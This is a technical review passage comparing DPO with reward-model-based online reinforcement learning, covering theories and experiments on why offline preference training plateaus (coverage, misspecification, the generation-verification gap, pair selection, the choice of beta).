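Razin and colleagues tested whether having to generate responses makes a model worse at ranking them. They used Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, because finding such a route can be very hard even though checking one is easy. After Pythia 1B was trained on pairs of valid and invalid routes, its implicit reward scored the valid route higher 99.3% of the time on new networks, compared with 98.0% for the reward model. Yet the same policy wrote no valid routes, even for the networks in its training data. The need to generate therefore can't be the general cause of poor ranking, though Razin and colleagues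 accept that it may still explain why DPO-trained policies write worse responses.

They also tested two differences between implicit rewards and separate reward models. An implicit reward depends on the internal vectors at every token, not just the last, and it subtracts the reference policy's log-probability. Training reward models on the vectors at every token did not remove the gap, and neither did dropping the reference policy from the implicit reward.

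### Which network is too limited

Shi and colleagues instead ask what happens with unlimited labels and perfect optimisation. The reward class is the set of reward functions that the reward network can express, and the policy class is the set of policies that the language model can express. The reward class is misspecified if it does not contain the true reward, and the policy class is misspecified if it does not contain the optimal policy.

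| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class is misspecified |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the optimal policy | Equal | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy class is misspecified | Reinforcement learning is at least as good | Either can be better |

When only the policy class is misspecified, reinforcement learning still learns the true reward and then finds the best policy the network can express. DPO has to fit the labels with the same limited network, and the policy that fits them best may not be the best policy. This happened in the three-response example by Gopalan and colleagues, where DPO moved away from the best response. The result also depends on which responses the pairs compare, and with mostly A–B comparisons the same policy would have moved towards A.

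Shi and colleagues proved that online sampling does not always help in this case. In one of their examples, online DPO ends with the same policy as offline DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its updates follow the true objective. Fresh responses with correct labels should remove the plateau if missing coverage causes it, but may not if the cause is that the policy network cannot express the right reward.

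DPO has the advantage in the top-right cell, which describes a common practice. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, trained a 175-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. If the reward model is too small to represent what raters want, reinforcement learning will optimise the wrong target, while DPO can use the full capacity of the policy. Shi and colleagues suggest that this explains why DPO beat PPO in one experiment in the paper that introduced DPO, where the reward model started from GPT-2 Large and trained for only three passes over the data.

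They tested the table with GPT-2 Large on safety preferences, comparing reinforcement learning with online DPO. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. Reinforcement learning did better with the weak policy and an exact reward, and DPO did better with the weak reward model and a full policy. With both weakened, DPO was ahead, probably because the reward model was the weaker of the two. The results fit the theory, but they don't show which cell of the table a large chat model belongs in, because the researchers created the limitations on purpose.

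One argument for this view is that a reward model has to score only finished responses, while a policy chooses one token at a time, so its probabilities must also reflect what is likely to follow. Suppose the first word of a response has no effect on quality, and the second word makes the response good (a reward of 1) or bad (0). The reference policy chooses a good second word half the time after first word A, but only 1% of the time after first word B. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy must raise the odds of A over B about 50-fold. A reward model can ignore the first word, but the policy has to learn a more complicated function that depends on the reference policy's probabilities as well as the raters' preferences.

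### How many comparisons a simple preference needs

The same complication can increase the number of labels DPO needs, even when both networks can express the right answer. Shi and colleagues prove this for two-token responses that a model describes with d features, where only k of the first token's features affect the reward. The error is the mean squared error in the reward differences between the paired responses. With n pairs and leaving out constants, it is

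- at most k log d / n for a reward model fitted by searching for the best k features;
- at most √(k log d / n) for a reward model fitted with a penalty on large weights, which is much faster to compute;
- at least d/n for DPO, whatever the fitting method, once n is of the order of d² or more.

DPO doesn't benefit from a simple reward because its target mixes the reward with the value of likely continuations. Even when the reward depends on only a few features, the policy DPO has to learn depends on nearly all of them.

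The theorem makes the strong assumptions that scores are linear in the features and that the second token's weights are already known. Its proof does not directly extend to three or more tokens. The theorem covers only reward models fitted with a method that looks for sparse solutions, which developers don't usually use. The lower limit for DPO applies only to very large datasets (d² is about 17 million pairs when d is 4,096). At that size, the bound for the faster reward-model method is higher than DPO's lower limit, so the theorem proves a gap only for the slow search.

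The saving may also be modest. Shi and colleagues cite an estimate that an effective reward model needs 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. With 4,096 features, k log d is about 1,400 to 2,600, so DPO would need roughly 1.6 to 2.9 times as many pairs as the reward model, ignoring constant factors.

Their experiment used 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from SafeRLHF, labelled either for overall quality or for safety. They trained GPT-2 Large both as a reward model and with DPO, until each version ranked at least 85% of its training pairs correctly. With both kinds of label, the reward model had the advantage as the number of pairs fell. This supports the claim that reward models learn more from little data, but it offers no evidence about the range from 10,000 to 100,000 pairs, where several of the DPO curves flatten.

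### Slower learning or a lasting gap

An advantage in sample efficiency cannot explain a true plateau. If DPO needs twice as many labeled pairs as the reward model to reach the same accuracy, its curve is the reward model's curve stretched over twice as many labels. Both curves approach the same limit, so the gap between them eventually shrinks.

In an earlier analysis of linear rewards and policies, *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) found that DPO can overtake reinforcement learning when there is enough data. Ignoring constants, the shortfall due to limited data is √(d_R/n) for reinforcement learning and d_P/(βn) for DPO, where n is the number of preference pairs and d_R and d_P are the numbers of reward and policy features. If both feature counts are 1,000 and β is 0.1, the two shortfalls are equal at 100,000 pairs, and DPO's is smaller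 beyond that. The KL penalty adds a shortfall to both methods. Lowering β reduces this shortfall but increases DPO's need for data, and the comparison then depends mainly on whether the policy has more features than the reward. If the reward class cannot represent the true reward, reinforcement learning also has an extra error that more data does not remove.

If a limited policy class causes a lasting gap, an offline method that relaxes the limit should do better than DPO without any sampling. Gopalan and colleagues built such a method, AuxDPO, which adds two adjustable numbers to the loss for each training pair. These numbers absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot express, which would otherwise distort the policy. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after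 DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. AuxDPO's 14-point gain over the starting model is surprisingly large for knowledge questions, given that the training used general preference data, and it needs replication. If it is replicated, part of DPO's shortfall comes from using one network as both policy and reward.

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) also report, in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, that EXPO, an offline method with no implicit reward, achieves higher win rates than DPO. Their theoretical case against DPO is weaker as an explanation of the gap, because the limitation they prove for DPO also applies to KL-regularised reinforcement learning. Neither method can improve the policy on prompts where the reference policy is poor without also moving it away from the ideal on prompts where the reference policy is already ideal. In KL-regularised reinforcement learning, this happens because the optimum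 changes the policy wherever two responses have different scores.

Some errors persist under both methods, so they cannot explain a difference between them. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, studied preferences that no set of scores can reproduce. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 73% of the time. The ranking is consistent, but under the Bradley-Terry formula the first two figures imply that A should beat C 88% of the time. The best-fitting scores give about 66%, 66% and 80%, and neither more labels nor a larger network will improve them. A separate reward model has the same problem because it also predicts preferences from differences between scores.

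Poor generalisation to new wording is the part of this view that best fits a plateau. More pairs from the same source repeat much of the same wording, so they may do little to make the implicit reward more accurate on responses phrased differently, which a changing policy is likely to write. Asghari and colleagues could not make online updates work well without a reward model, which also fits, though it has other possible causes. However, ranking accuracy is only an indirect measure of how well a policy writes. In the example from Yang and colleagues, the implicit reward ranked the responses correctly, but the policy still favoured the worse one.

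If the wording explanation is right, adding pairs in the same style should leave the accuracy gap on reworded responses roughly unchanged, while adding the same number of pairs with more varied wording should narrow it. The existing experiments do not test this. Shi and colleagues varied the number of pairs but stopped at 9,000, and neither Lin and colleagues nor Razin and colleagues varied it in their main comparisons.

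## The view that judging responses is easier to learn than writing them

A separate reward model often ranks new responses better than DPO's implicit reward does, even when both start from the same network and use the same labels. Swamy and colleagues suggest that this happens because, on some tasks, judging responses is easier to learn than writing them, a difference researchers call the generation-verification gap. People, for example, can often recognise a good summary more easily than they can write one. If the same is true of neural networks, training a reward model and then training the policy to score well on it should require fewer labels than training the policy on the labels directly.

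### Why a reward model should not help

The argument starts from the puzzle of why online reinforcement learning does better when neither its reward model nor its sampling adds information about the raters. The data processing inequality, a result from information theory, implies that processing data cannot add information about its source. Training a reward model can even lose information, so skipping it ought to be at least as good.

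Two familiar arguments for online reinforcement learning don't explain why it keeps gaining after offline preference training levels off. The first is that a robot can learn to recover from its own mistakes by practising, but a language model normally can't delete a token it has written. The second, from older theory, assumes that the reward comes from a much smaller family of functions than the policy, but developers of language models often use a reward model at least as large as the policy.

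The proof that DPO and reinforcement learning share an optimum has two steps. Every policy defines a score for each response through its log-probability, so every policy is also a reward model. If the separate reward network can express exactly the same scores, the two methods minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, so they must find the same minimum. Reinforcement learning then minimises the KL divergence from the policy that is optimal for those scores. DPO has already found that policy, so the smallest divergence is zero and reinforcement learning returns the same policy.

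But if several policies fit the labels equally well, the theorem shows only that both methods have the same set of best policies. The two methods may still pick different policies from that set, so the coverage explanation could still be right.

The first version of the paper includes a related result about SPIN, an online method that treats a human demonstration as the preferred response and the policy's own sample as the rejected one. With a linear loss, SPIN's average update is the same as ordinary SFT's. The rejected samples do not affect the average update because the policy's probabilities must add up to one, so an update cannot lower the probability of every response.

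### Learning the judge first

Swamy and colleagues use a maze to show how a judge can be easier to learn than a policy. A judge needs only a simple rule, such as "reach the exit without crossing a wall", while a policy needs the right direction at every point. Suppose a maze has 100 junctions with two ways forward at each, and raters all want the quickest route to one of 16 exits. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible policies, and each comparison of two routes gives at most one bit, so identifying an arbitrary policy takes at least 100 comparisons. Identifying the exit can take as few as four comparisons. The map then determines the best direction at every junction, including those that no rated route passed through.

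This is consistent with the data processing inequality. The labels contain no more information than before, but the two-stage method needs less information from them because it computes the rest. For a language model, the reinforcement-learning stage does this by searching for text that the judge scores highly.

A second theorem makes this idea precise for any set of simple reward functions and the policies that are optimal for them. A developer can choose the reward function that best fits the labels and then optimise a policy for it, or fit a policy directly to the labels while considering only the policies in that set. Both methods give the same result if the policy network can express every policy in the set. The advantage therefore comes from ruling out policies that are not optimal for any simple reward function. An offline method that could rule them out would do equally well, but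 Swamy and colleagues know of no way to do this without training a reward model first.

DPO doesn't get this benefit, because its policy must also reflect how each partial response is likely to continue. With β at 1 and no reference policy, the score that the network must learn for adding token a to a partial response s is

Q(s, a) = log Σ exp r(x, y),

where the sum covers every complete response that begins with s followed by a. The mapping between rewards and policies runs both ways, but going from r to Q requires solving a planning problem.

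This view also assumes that large networks need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones. Without that assumption, a standard counting argument implies that the reward model would learn no faster than the policy if their networks can express equally many functions. There is considerable evidence that deep learning has this bias toward simple functions, although researchers disagree about its cause.

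### The summarisation experiments

Swamy and colleagues tested the idea on TL;DR, with about 93,000 preference pairs and Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. They used the same DPO loss and settings for the offline and online runs. The reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy, trained on the same pairs and had one extra layer to produce the score. For online DPO, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new pair. The figures are win rates against human-written summaries, judged by GPT-4o and averaged over three runs.

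| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes over the data | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from the SFT model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Offline and online DPO from the SFT model took the same number of gradient steps, so extra training can't explain the gap of about six points. For the smaller model, a second pass of offline DPO added 2.5 points, while a round of online DPO in its place added 9.6. That round used no new human labels, so the reward model had learned something from the original pairs that the policy had not learned, or at least was not using.

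A model might also win by exploiting GPT-4o's preferences. To check for this, the team measured how well each policy fitted the human labels, with a penalty for its KL divergence from the reference policy. The round of online DPO improved this measure too, which is surprising because only offline DPO trains the policy directly on those labels.

"Online" has a limited meaning here. To save computing time, the team sampled all the summaries once, from the starting policy. The gains therefore came from newly written and newly scored pairs, without continuous sampling from the current policy.

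### Explanations the team tested

Online samples might help simply by making optimisation easier, even if they are redundant, just as a Sudoku puzzle is easier to solve with more squares filled in, even if the original squares already determine the answer. If so, more samples should help more. The team nearly tripled the online training data by adding the prompts from the SFT dataset, but the win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one.

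The reward model did not need data from a wide range of sources to improve on offline DPO, which counts against the explanation that reward models help by making better use of varied data. The human comparisons in TL;DR include summaries from many models. The team replaced them with pairs written by the SFT model alone and labelled by GPT-4o. Offline DPO then reached 56.8%, and a further round of online DPO raised this to 65.2%. This gain of 8.4 points was close to the 9.6 points with the original data.

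One result from the same experiment fits this view less well. Online DPO from the SFT model scored 58.8%, only two points above offline DPO, whereas it had led by more than six points on the original data. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, because both methods were now training on the SFT model's own summaries and only the labels differed. But summaries were no easier to write than before, so if online DPO had led because judging is easier to learn than writing, its lead should have stayed about the same. Much of the original lead may have come from training on the model's own text, although the switch from human labels to GPT-4o's makes the comparison imperfect.

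They also argue that poor control of the KL divergence can't be the whole explanation. Adding a KL penalty to DPO, as HyPO does, doesn't close the gap with fully online methods, and SimPO, an offline method with no reference policy, performs well on several benchmarks. Their remaining point, that both arms of their experiment used the same regulariser, is weaker because a regulariser's effect depends on the responses in the data. In the online arm those were the policy's own summaries, so the same formula constrained the text that the policy was likely to write. They accept that coverage contributes to the gap.

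They reject the idea that on-policy samples are valuable in themselves mainly by argument. The samples add no information about raters, and they are not strictly necessary, because a computer with unlimited time could calculate the optimal policy from the reward model alone. This argument leaves open whether sampling is the only practical way to use the information already in the reward model.

### Why the reward model fits better

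The experiments did not rule out the explanation that reward models generalise better. The team measured the probability each kind of model assigned to raters' choices on unseen pairs. A model that had learned nothing would score 0.5.

| Type of reward model | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO's implicit reward | 0.526 | 0.545 |
| Implicit reward without a reference policy | 0.567 | 0.598 |
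| Separate reward model | 0.593 | 0.610 |

The ranking was the same when each model had to pick the best of 25 new summaries. Swamy and colleagues think the better generalisation itself needs explaining, and they attribute it to a policy being harder to learn. Yet removing the reference policy accounts for most of the difference in the table, so building the score out of token probabilities can explain only the remaining 0.026 for the smaller model and 0.012 for the larger. The separate reward models also had ten times the learning rate of the implicit ones and half the batch size. The team chose the lower rate because it gave the best DPO policies, but it may have left the implicit rewards undertrained.

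The Hamiltonian-cycle test by Razin and colleagues challenges the proposed cause more directly, because writing responses was far harder than judging them, yet the implicit reward showed no deficit in judging. They instead blame sensitivity to wording, which could lower accuracy whether or not good responses are hard to write.

The limit in the theorem on implicit rewards also applies to reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. If correct answers score δ and incorrect answers score zero, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of a correct answer by the same factor, e^(δ/β), so even a perfect judge helps little if the reference policy almost never writes a correct answer.

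### Can "simpler" describe a reward model as large as the policy?

This view concerns the function that the network learns, not its number of parameters, but Swamy and colleagues looked for evidence by varying the sizes of the policy and the reward model separately. For a policy with 6.9 billion parameters, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model chose the best of up to 25 summaries almost as well as one of the policy's own size. For a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a larger reward model brought no clear benefit. Larger policies did write better summaries. They conclude that judging summaries takes a smaller network than writing them.

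Another possible explanation is that 93,000 noisy labels contain limited information about raters, and a small reward model already extracts most of it, leaving little for a larger one to learn. Larger policies still do better because larger pretrained models write better text even before preference training. Hou and colleagues did find that a larger reward model helped modestly, mainly on reasoning tasks, where checking an answer may be harder than checking a short summary.

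### Removing the gap on purpose

If online training does better because judging responses is easier than writing them, its advantage should disappear on tasks where judging is as hard as writing. The team created two such tasks for the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

One task was to summarise each post in at most two words, using training pairs that GPT-4o wrote and ranked. Such short summaries need little planning, so learning a policy should be hardly more difficult than learning a reward. In the other task, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human summary not given to the model. A perfect reward model would have to encode the hidden summary for each post, and a policy with the same information could copy it out.

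| Task | Offline DPO | Then a round of online DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full summaries, win rate | 49.7% | 59.3% | +9.6 points |
| Two-word summaries, win rate | 21.9% | 23.2% | +1.3 points |
| Full summaries, ROUGE-L | 0.354 | 0.352 | −0.002 |

The advantage nearly vanished in the first case and vanished in the second. The two-word result comes from 6,000 test posts, so the small gain may be real. On ROUGE-L, a second pass of offline DPO reached 0.358, which suggests the offline model still had some room to improve.

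These successful predictions support the theory, but other explanations predict them too. A fixed dataset covers two-word summaries better than full ones because there are far fewer plausible ones, so the coverage view also predicts a smaller gap. With ROUGE-L, the reward model has no access to the hidden summary and probably scores new responses inaccurately. Almost any theory would predict that online training fails with an inaccurate reward model. A more decisive test would use long responses and a reward that is easy to learn, but make good responses just as easy to write.

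### Facts, stories and other kinds of judging

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish three kinds of gap between judging an answer and producing one: computational, as in checking a proof; aesthetic, as in recognising good prose; and factual, as in recognising a name that one can't recall. They studied factual gaps because they could control exactly what text the models were trained on. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and trained eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten paraphrases of each. They then asked the models either to state each fact or to judge whether a proposed answer was right. The training included neither kind of question.

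The models consistently learned to recognise the facts before they could recall them. Further training closed the gap in most cases, although one small model still had one at the end. When training moved on to unrelated facts, recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly. These results support the claim that judging is easier to learn, and the closing gap resembles what Swamy and colleagues predict for unlimited preference data.

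When a fact changes, a model can be better at writing the answer than at judging it. The team rewrote every training sentence with a new answer, and the models soon gave that answer when asked. But when asked to judge, they accepted both the new answer and the old one. Nothing in the training data showed that the old answer was now wrong. Using such a model as the judge could therefore reward outdated answers.

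Tests on commercial models gave similar results. GPT-5.4 was right about half the time when asked for the score of a basketball game from around 2013. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones, so given one of each, it would accept the correct score and reject the other about 70% of the time. The models never became fully reliable at recalling or recognizing winning lottery numbers, which few texts repeat, but they did both well for recent share prices, which many texts report. A gap between recall and recognition appeared only at intermediate levels of exposure. These experiments tested recognition after ordinary training on text, not reward models trained on preferences, so they support the principle more than its application to DPO.

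Creative writing seems a natural case of an aesthetic gap. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 models write several stories for each prompt and pick the best by comparing them in pairs. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen stories to single attempts, by a margin that grew with the number of stories and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion one. But almost any judge that does better than chance would pick stories that beat single attempts, so the result shows that a model's judgement is good enough to be useful without showing that judging takes less data to learn than writing.

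A useful judge also did not guarantee continued progress. When Motwani and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model online against a fixed list of criteria, its win rate over the starting model levelled off at 55 to 65% within a few hundred steps. The win rate reached about 75% after 1,300 steps with a method that compared stories in pairs and added a new criterion every 100 steps.

### Which tasks should show a plateau

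On this view, DPO should fall furthest behind when good responses take a lot of planning but are easy to assess. Swamy and colleagues expect a larger gap in long conversations and in tasks where a model acts over many steps, though they did not test either. Xu and colleagues found one of the largest gaps between PPO and DPO in competition programming, which fits this description, but PPO had the advantage of running the programs on real tests. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) offers wider but less specific support. It reports that online DPO beat offline DPO by a wide margin both on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended instructions, where online DPO's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate was 56.6% higher in relative terms.

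The gap should be small for short answers, classification and tasks where checking a response takes as much work as producing it. The vision-text task, where DPO kept improving up to 100,000 examples, may be one of these. A judge has to read a long document to tell whether an answer about it is right, and reading it was the hard part for the model.

More samples without more labels should soon stop helping, and the small gain from tripling the online data fits this. But more labels should help DPO too. With enough of them, the data would determine the right policy without a simple judge, and the gap between DPO and online reinforcement learning would close.

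The first version of the paper tested this by training offline and online DPO on different fractions of the same preference data. Online DPO stayed roughly 10 to 12 points ahead at every fraction, so the two methods gained about equally from extra labels. Swamy and colleagues suggest that larger datasets let the reward model learn more complicated rewards, each still simpler than its optimal policy, and that closing the gap would take far more data than TL;DR contains. The revised paper omits this test, and its full-data results show a smaller lead of about six points. Both versions show a steady lead for online training, but neither shows offline training leveling off while online training keeps improving.

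## The view that the plateau comes from the data and tuning, not from offline training

Sceptics argue that a flat DPO curve usually comes from poor pairs, a badly chosen β or too small a comparison, and that online methods level off too. They therefore doubt that the contrast between offline and online training needs a special explanation. Some measurements support them. Offline DPO was still improving at 100,000 pairs on the vision-text task, and training on a tenth of UltraFeedback, chosen for high preference variance, worked about as well as training on all of it. If better pairs and settings are enough to keep DPO improving, then fixing the data in advance does not cause the plateau.

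### An online method that did worse with more data

*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* reports the sharpest reversal of the usual pattern. It compared four methods on MATH, a set of competition math problems. During training, GRPO sampled eight solutions to each problem and gave each a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 if not. RFT, or rejection-sampling fine-tuning, is SFT on a model's own correct solutions.

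| Method | 100 examples | 500 examples | 7,500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44% | 61% | 72% |
| RFT | 52% | 49% | 47% |
| GRPO | 49% | 70% | 48% |
| DPO | 67–71% | 74% | 78% |

The team blames GRPO's result on missing gradients. If all eight solutions to a problem are correct, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. If the model solves a problem with probability p and GRPO samples K solutions, the chance of this happening is

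(1 − p)ᴷ + pᴷ.

When K is 8, the chance is below 1% if p is 0.5, 43% if p is 0.1 and 92% if p is 0.01. DPO avoids this because each stored pair contains a correct and an incorrect solution, even if the current policy rarely solves the problem.

In a second experiment, online sampling ran out of new solutions. The share of 7,500 problems for which the model had found a correct solution rose from 37% to 56% by the fourth round and did not increase in the fifth.

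Missing gradients explain a stall better than they explain the drop from 70% to 48%. The 500 problems and the 7,500 presumably have a similar mix of difficulty, so GRPO should produce tied groups about equally often at the start of both runs. GRPO's accuracy also depended on how the team chose its samples. In a smaller test with 100 problems and four samples each, choosing more varied solutions raised accuracy from 24% to 53%.

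The paper gives no error bars for these scores and doesn't define the accuracy reported in the table. In some other experiments, the team used 100 held-out problems and counted a success when the model gave the correct solution a higher probability than the incorrect one. If the table uses the same test, guessing would score 50%, and DPO's rise from 74% to 78% would be within the sampling error. The test would also favour DPO, which trains on that kind of comparison.

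### Rankings that change with model size

Results from separate studies are hard to compare because the studies use different code, models and data. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) removed many of these differences by running eight methods in one code base on Qwen 2.5 models. The training problems came from GSM8K. DPO trained on pairs of the models' own answers, SFT trained on the reference solutions, and SGRPO, a version of GRPO, trained online on four new solutions per problem. SimPO is the offline method that does not use a reference policy.

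| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 85.8% |
| SGRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | not run |

Online training with SGRPO scored slightly below DPO at the smallest model size and nine points above it at 1.5 billion parameters. The first gap is about as large as the sampling error on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, so the two methods were close to tied at that size, although SGRPO used 46 times as much compute. Li suggests that the larger model solved enough problems to learn from its own successes. SimPO went from the worst offline method to the best as model size increased, so testing only one size could give a misleading comparison of these methods.

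Some of the changes come from answer format. At 3 billion parameters, the untrained model scored 10.7% when the test required a particular format and 62.9% when it didn't. At 7 billion parameters, format also accounts for part of SimPO's lead over SFT.

The choice of online loss mattered more than whether training was online or offline. At 1.5 billion parameters, GSPO, a variant that weights whole responses instead of tokens, scored 39.6%, and CISPO, which clips the weights differently, collapsed to 5.2%. If Li had tried only one of these losses, DPO would have looked far better than online training.

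Changing the offline loss had much less effect. Li found no significant winner among 20 variants of DPO, but that result is weaker evidence than it sounds. The best variant, ORPO, averaged 4.1 points more than DPO over five runs and still missed the strict threshold required for 19 comparisons. Li also used each variant's published default settings instead of tuning them. A data loader fault had made earlier runs with different random seeds identical, and Li warns that the same fault may have hidden random variation in other studies.

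Li's results support the sceptics' complaint about small comparisons, but they don't show how performance changes with the amount of data, because every run used the same set of problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, online training still beat DPO, and by more than any other method did. That advantage disappeared on MATH, where five methods finished within 0.54 points of one another, but those models had trained only on GSM8K, so the MATH result measures transfer to another test.

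### Choosing the two responses in a pair

How preference pairs are chosen can determine whether extra samples help or hurt. In a common recipe, a developer samples several responses to each prompt from the starting model, scores them with a reward model, and pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) varied the number of samples when training Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO on UltraFeedback prompts. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

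They then kept the best of the 400 responses as the preferred one and changed only the rejected one.

| Score of the rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 42.0% |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% |
| One standard deviation below the mean | 48.3% |
| Mean | 48.2% |
| One standard deviation above the mean | 42.3% |
| Two standard deviations above the mean | 28.4% |

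Using a response about two standard deviations below the mean as the rejected one turned the decline into a gain. A response at the mean worked nearly as well, so the main lesson is to avoid rejecting either the very worst responses or those almost as good as the preferred one.

If scores follow a bell curve, the lowest of 5 samples is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 400 is about 3 below. Pairs with a gap this wide produced the lowest training loss but not the best policy. Xiao and colleagues argue that the learning signal fades as the gap between the two scores widens. However, their derivation puts the reward model's scores into the DPO loss, which actually contains only the policy's log-ratios. A simpler possibility is that the worst responses have obvious faults that a policy can learn to avoid without learning what separates a good answer from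 an ordinary one.

Their practical recipe uses the best of all the samples as the preferred response and the lowest-scoring of five random samples as the rejected one. All four models they tested improved as the total number of samples rose from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop in one between 100 and 200. With a different reward model, the gains eventually levelled off. The prompts and reward model stayed the same as the number of samples grew, so the experiment shows how to gain more from extra samples rather than from extra human labels.

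In experiments by Pan and colleagues, the quality of the preferred response mattered more than that of the rejected one. They used a reward model to sort several responses to each UltraFeedback prompt into five quality levels, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been through SFT. When the worst response was always the rejected one, raising the preferred response through four quality levels increased the AlpacaEval win rate from 25.8% to 26.7%, 30.9% and 36.5%. When the best response was always the preferred one, changing the rejected response moved the win rate only between 33.6% and 36.5%. In another test, roughly halving the quality gap while keeping the same preferred responses lowered the win rate by 1.4 points.

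The two studies are compatible. The five levels did not include the kind of outlier that appears once in 400 samples, and Xiao and colleagues also found that the choice of rejected response made little difference within the ordinary range. Together, the results suggest that gains from DPO will slow if a developer keeps adding pairs of the same middling quality.

Labels also vary in quality. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained models on five public DPO datasets with identical settings. The average benchmark score of a Llama model rose from 50.1 to 54.0 with the best dataset but only to 50.2 with the worst. In four of the five, a reward model agreed with only 70 to 80% of the labels, though disagreement with one reward model doesn't prove that a label is wrong. The researchers used ratings of prompt quality and the reward model's scores to build a mixture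 that was 30% smaller than the best dataset and performed better on key benchmarks, which shows that a larger dataset can be worse.

*Margin Dynamics* includes a formula for the effect of wrong labels. If a random fraction ε of the labels is wrong and the rest are perfectly consistent, the difference between the two log-ratios stops growing at

(1/β) · log[(1 − ε)/ε].

With β at 0.1, that limit is 46 when 1% of the labels are wrong and 11 when 25% are. Adding more pairs with the same error rate does not change it. Wrong labels also limit a reward model, whose score gap stops growing at log[(1 − ε)/ε], where ε is the error rate. Reinforcement learning on that reward model with the same β then has the same optimal policy as DPO. Random label errors can therefore explain why both methods level off, but not why DPO levels off first.

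### What β changes besides the penalty

In theory, a lower β lets the policy move further from the reference policy. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, found that in practice it can do the opposite. Let Δ be the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to Δ has size

β · σ(−βΔ),

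so β has two effects. It determines how large Δ must become before a pair loses its influence, and it also multiplies every update. At the start of training, Δ is zero and the size is β/2. Cutting β to a tenth therefore makes the first updates a tenth as large.

Suppose that training effectively stops when this gradient falls below some small value τ, which depends on random noise, the learning-rate schedule and the length of the run. Solving for Δ gives the point where it stops:

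Δ_stop = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1).

If β is no more than 2τ, the gradient is too small from the start and the policy hardly moves. The distance Δ_stop is greatest when β is about 4.6τ and shrinks as β rises further. With τ at 0.0006, close to Kruzhilov's estimate for one experiment, Δ_stop is zero at a β of 0.001, about 424 at 0.002, 275 at 0.01 and 51 at 0.1.

The experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, and the results followed the same general pattern. The KL divergence from the reference policy was 0.83 per token with β at 0.002 and 0.54 with β at 0.01, while the smallest values of β left the policy near its starting point. These differences were hard to detect from the loss, which depends only on the product βΔ, so two runs can have nearly identical loss curves even though one policy has moved several times as far as the other.

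This complicates using a lower β to test whether DPO has reached its theoretical limit. If the learning rate stays the same, the policy may move less simply because the updates are smaller, so a fair test has to tune β and the learning rate together.

The effect was easiest to see with plain gradient descent. Most developers use AdamW, an optimiser that rescales updates according to the size of recent gradients, and Kruzhilov found that this rescaling hides much of the effect unless β is very small. Many DPO runs set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so updates that are too small from the start probably explain few of the published plateaus. Poor tuning of β and the learning rate together could explain more.

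The frozen reference policy can also slow DPO down, because the weight on each pair shrinks as Δ grows. Without collecting new labels, *Margin Dynamics* periodically replaced the reference policy with the current one, which resets Δ to zero and restores the full weight. On pairs of the model's own mathematics solutions, DPO's best accuracy was 50% with a frozen reference, 68% when it was replaced every 2,000 steps and 73% when it was replaced every 200.

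But replacing the reference also weakens the penalty for moving away from the original model. If each stage reached its optimum, training for T stages with the same β would give the same policy as training once with β/T. So the gain may come partly from letting the policy move further from the original model. Either way, the run with the frozen reference stopped improving before it had learned everything it could from its data.

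### Olmo 3 and learning from contrast

The strongest practical case for better pairs comes from *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models. The developers had already fine-tuned their reasoning model on worked solutions, and more SFT on solutions from Qwen3 32B, a strong open model, made it worse. The model improved when they used the same solutions as the preferred responses in DPO pairs, with much weaker solutions as the rejected ones. In the dataset for the 7-billion-parameter model, the weak solutions came from Qwen3 0.6B.

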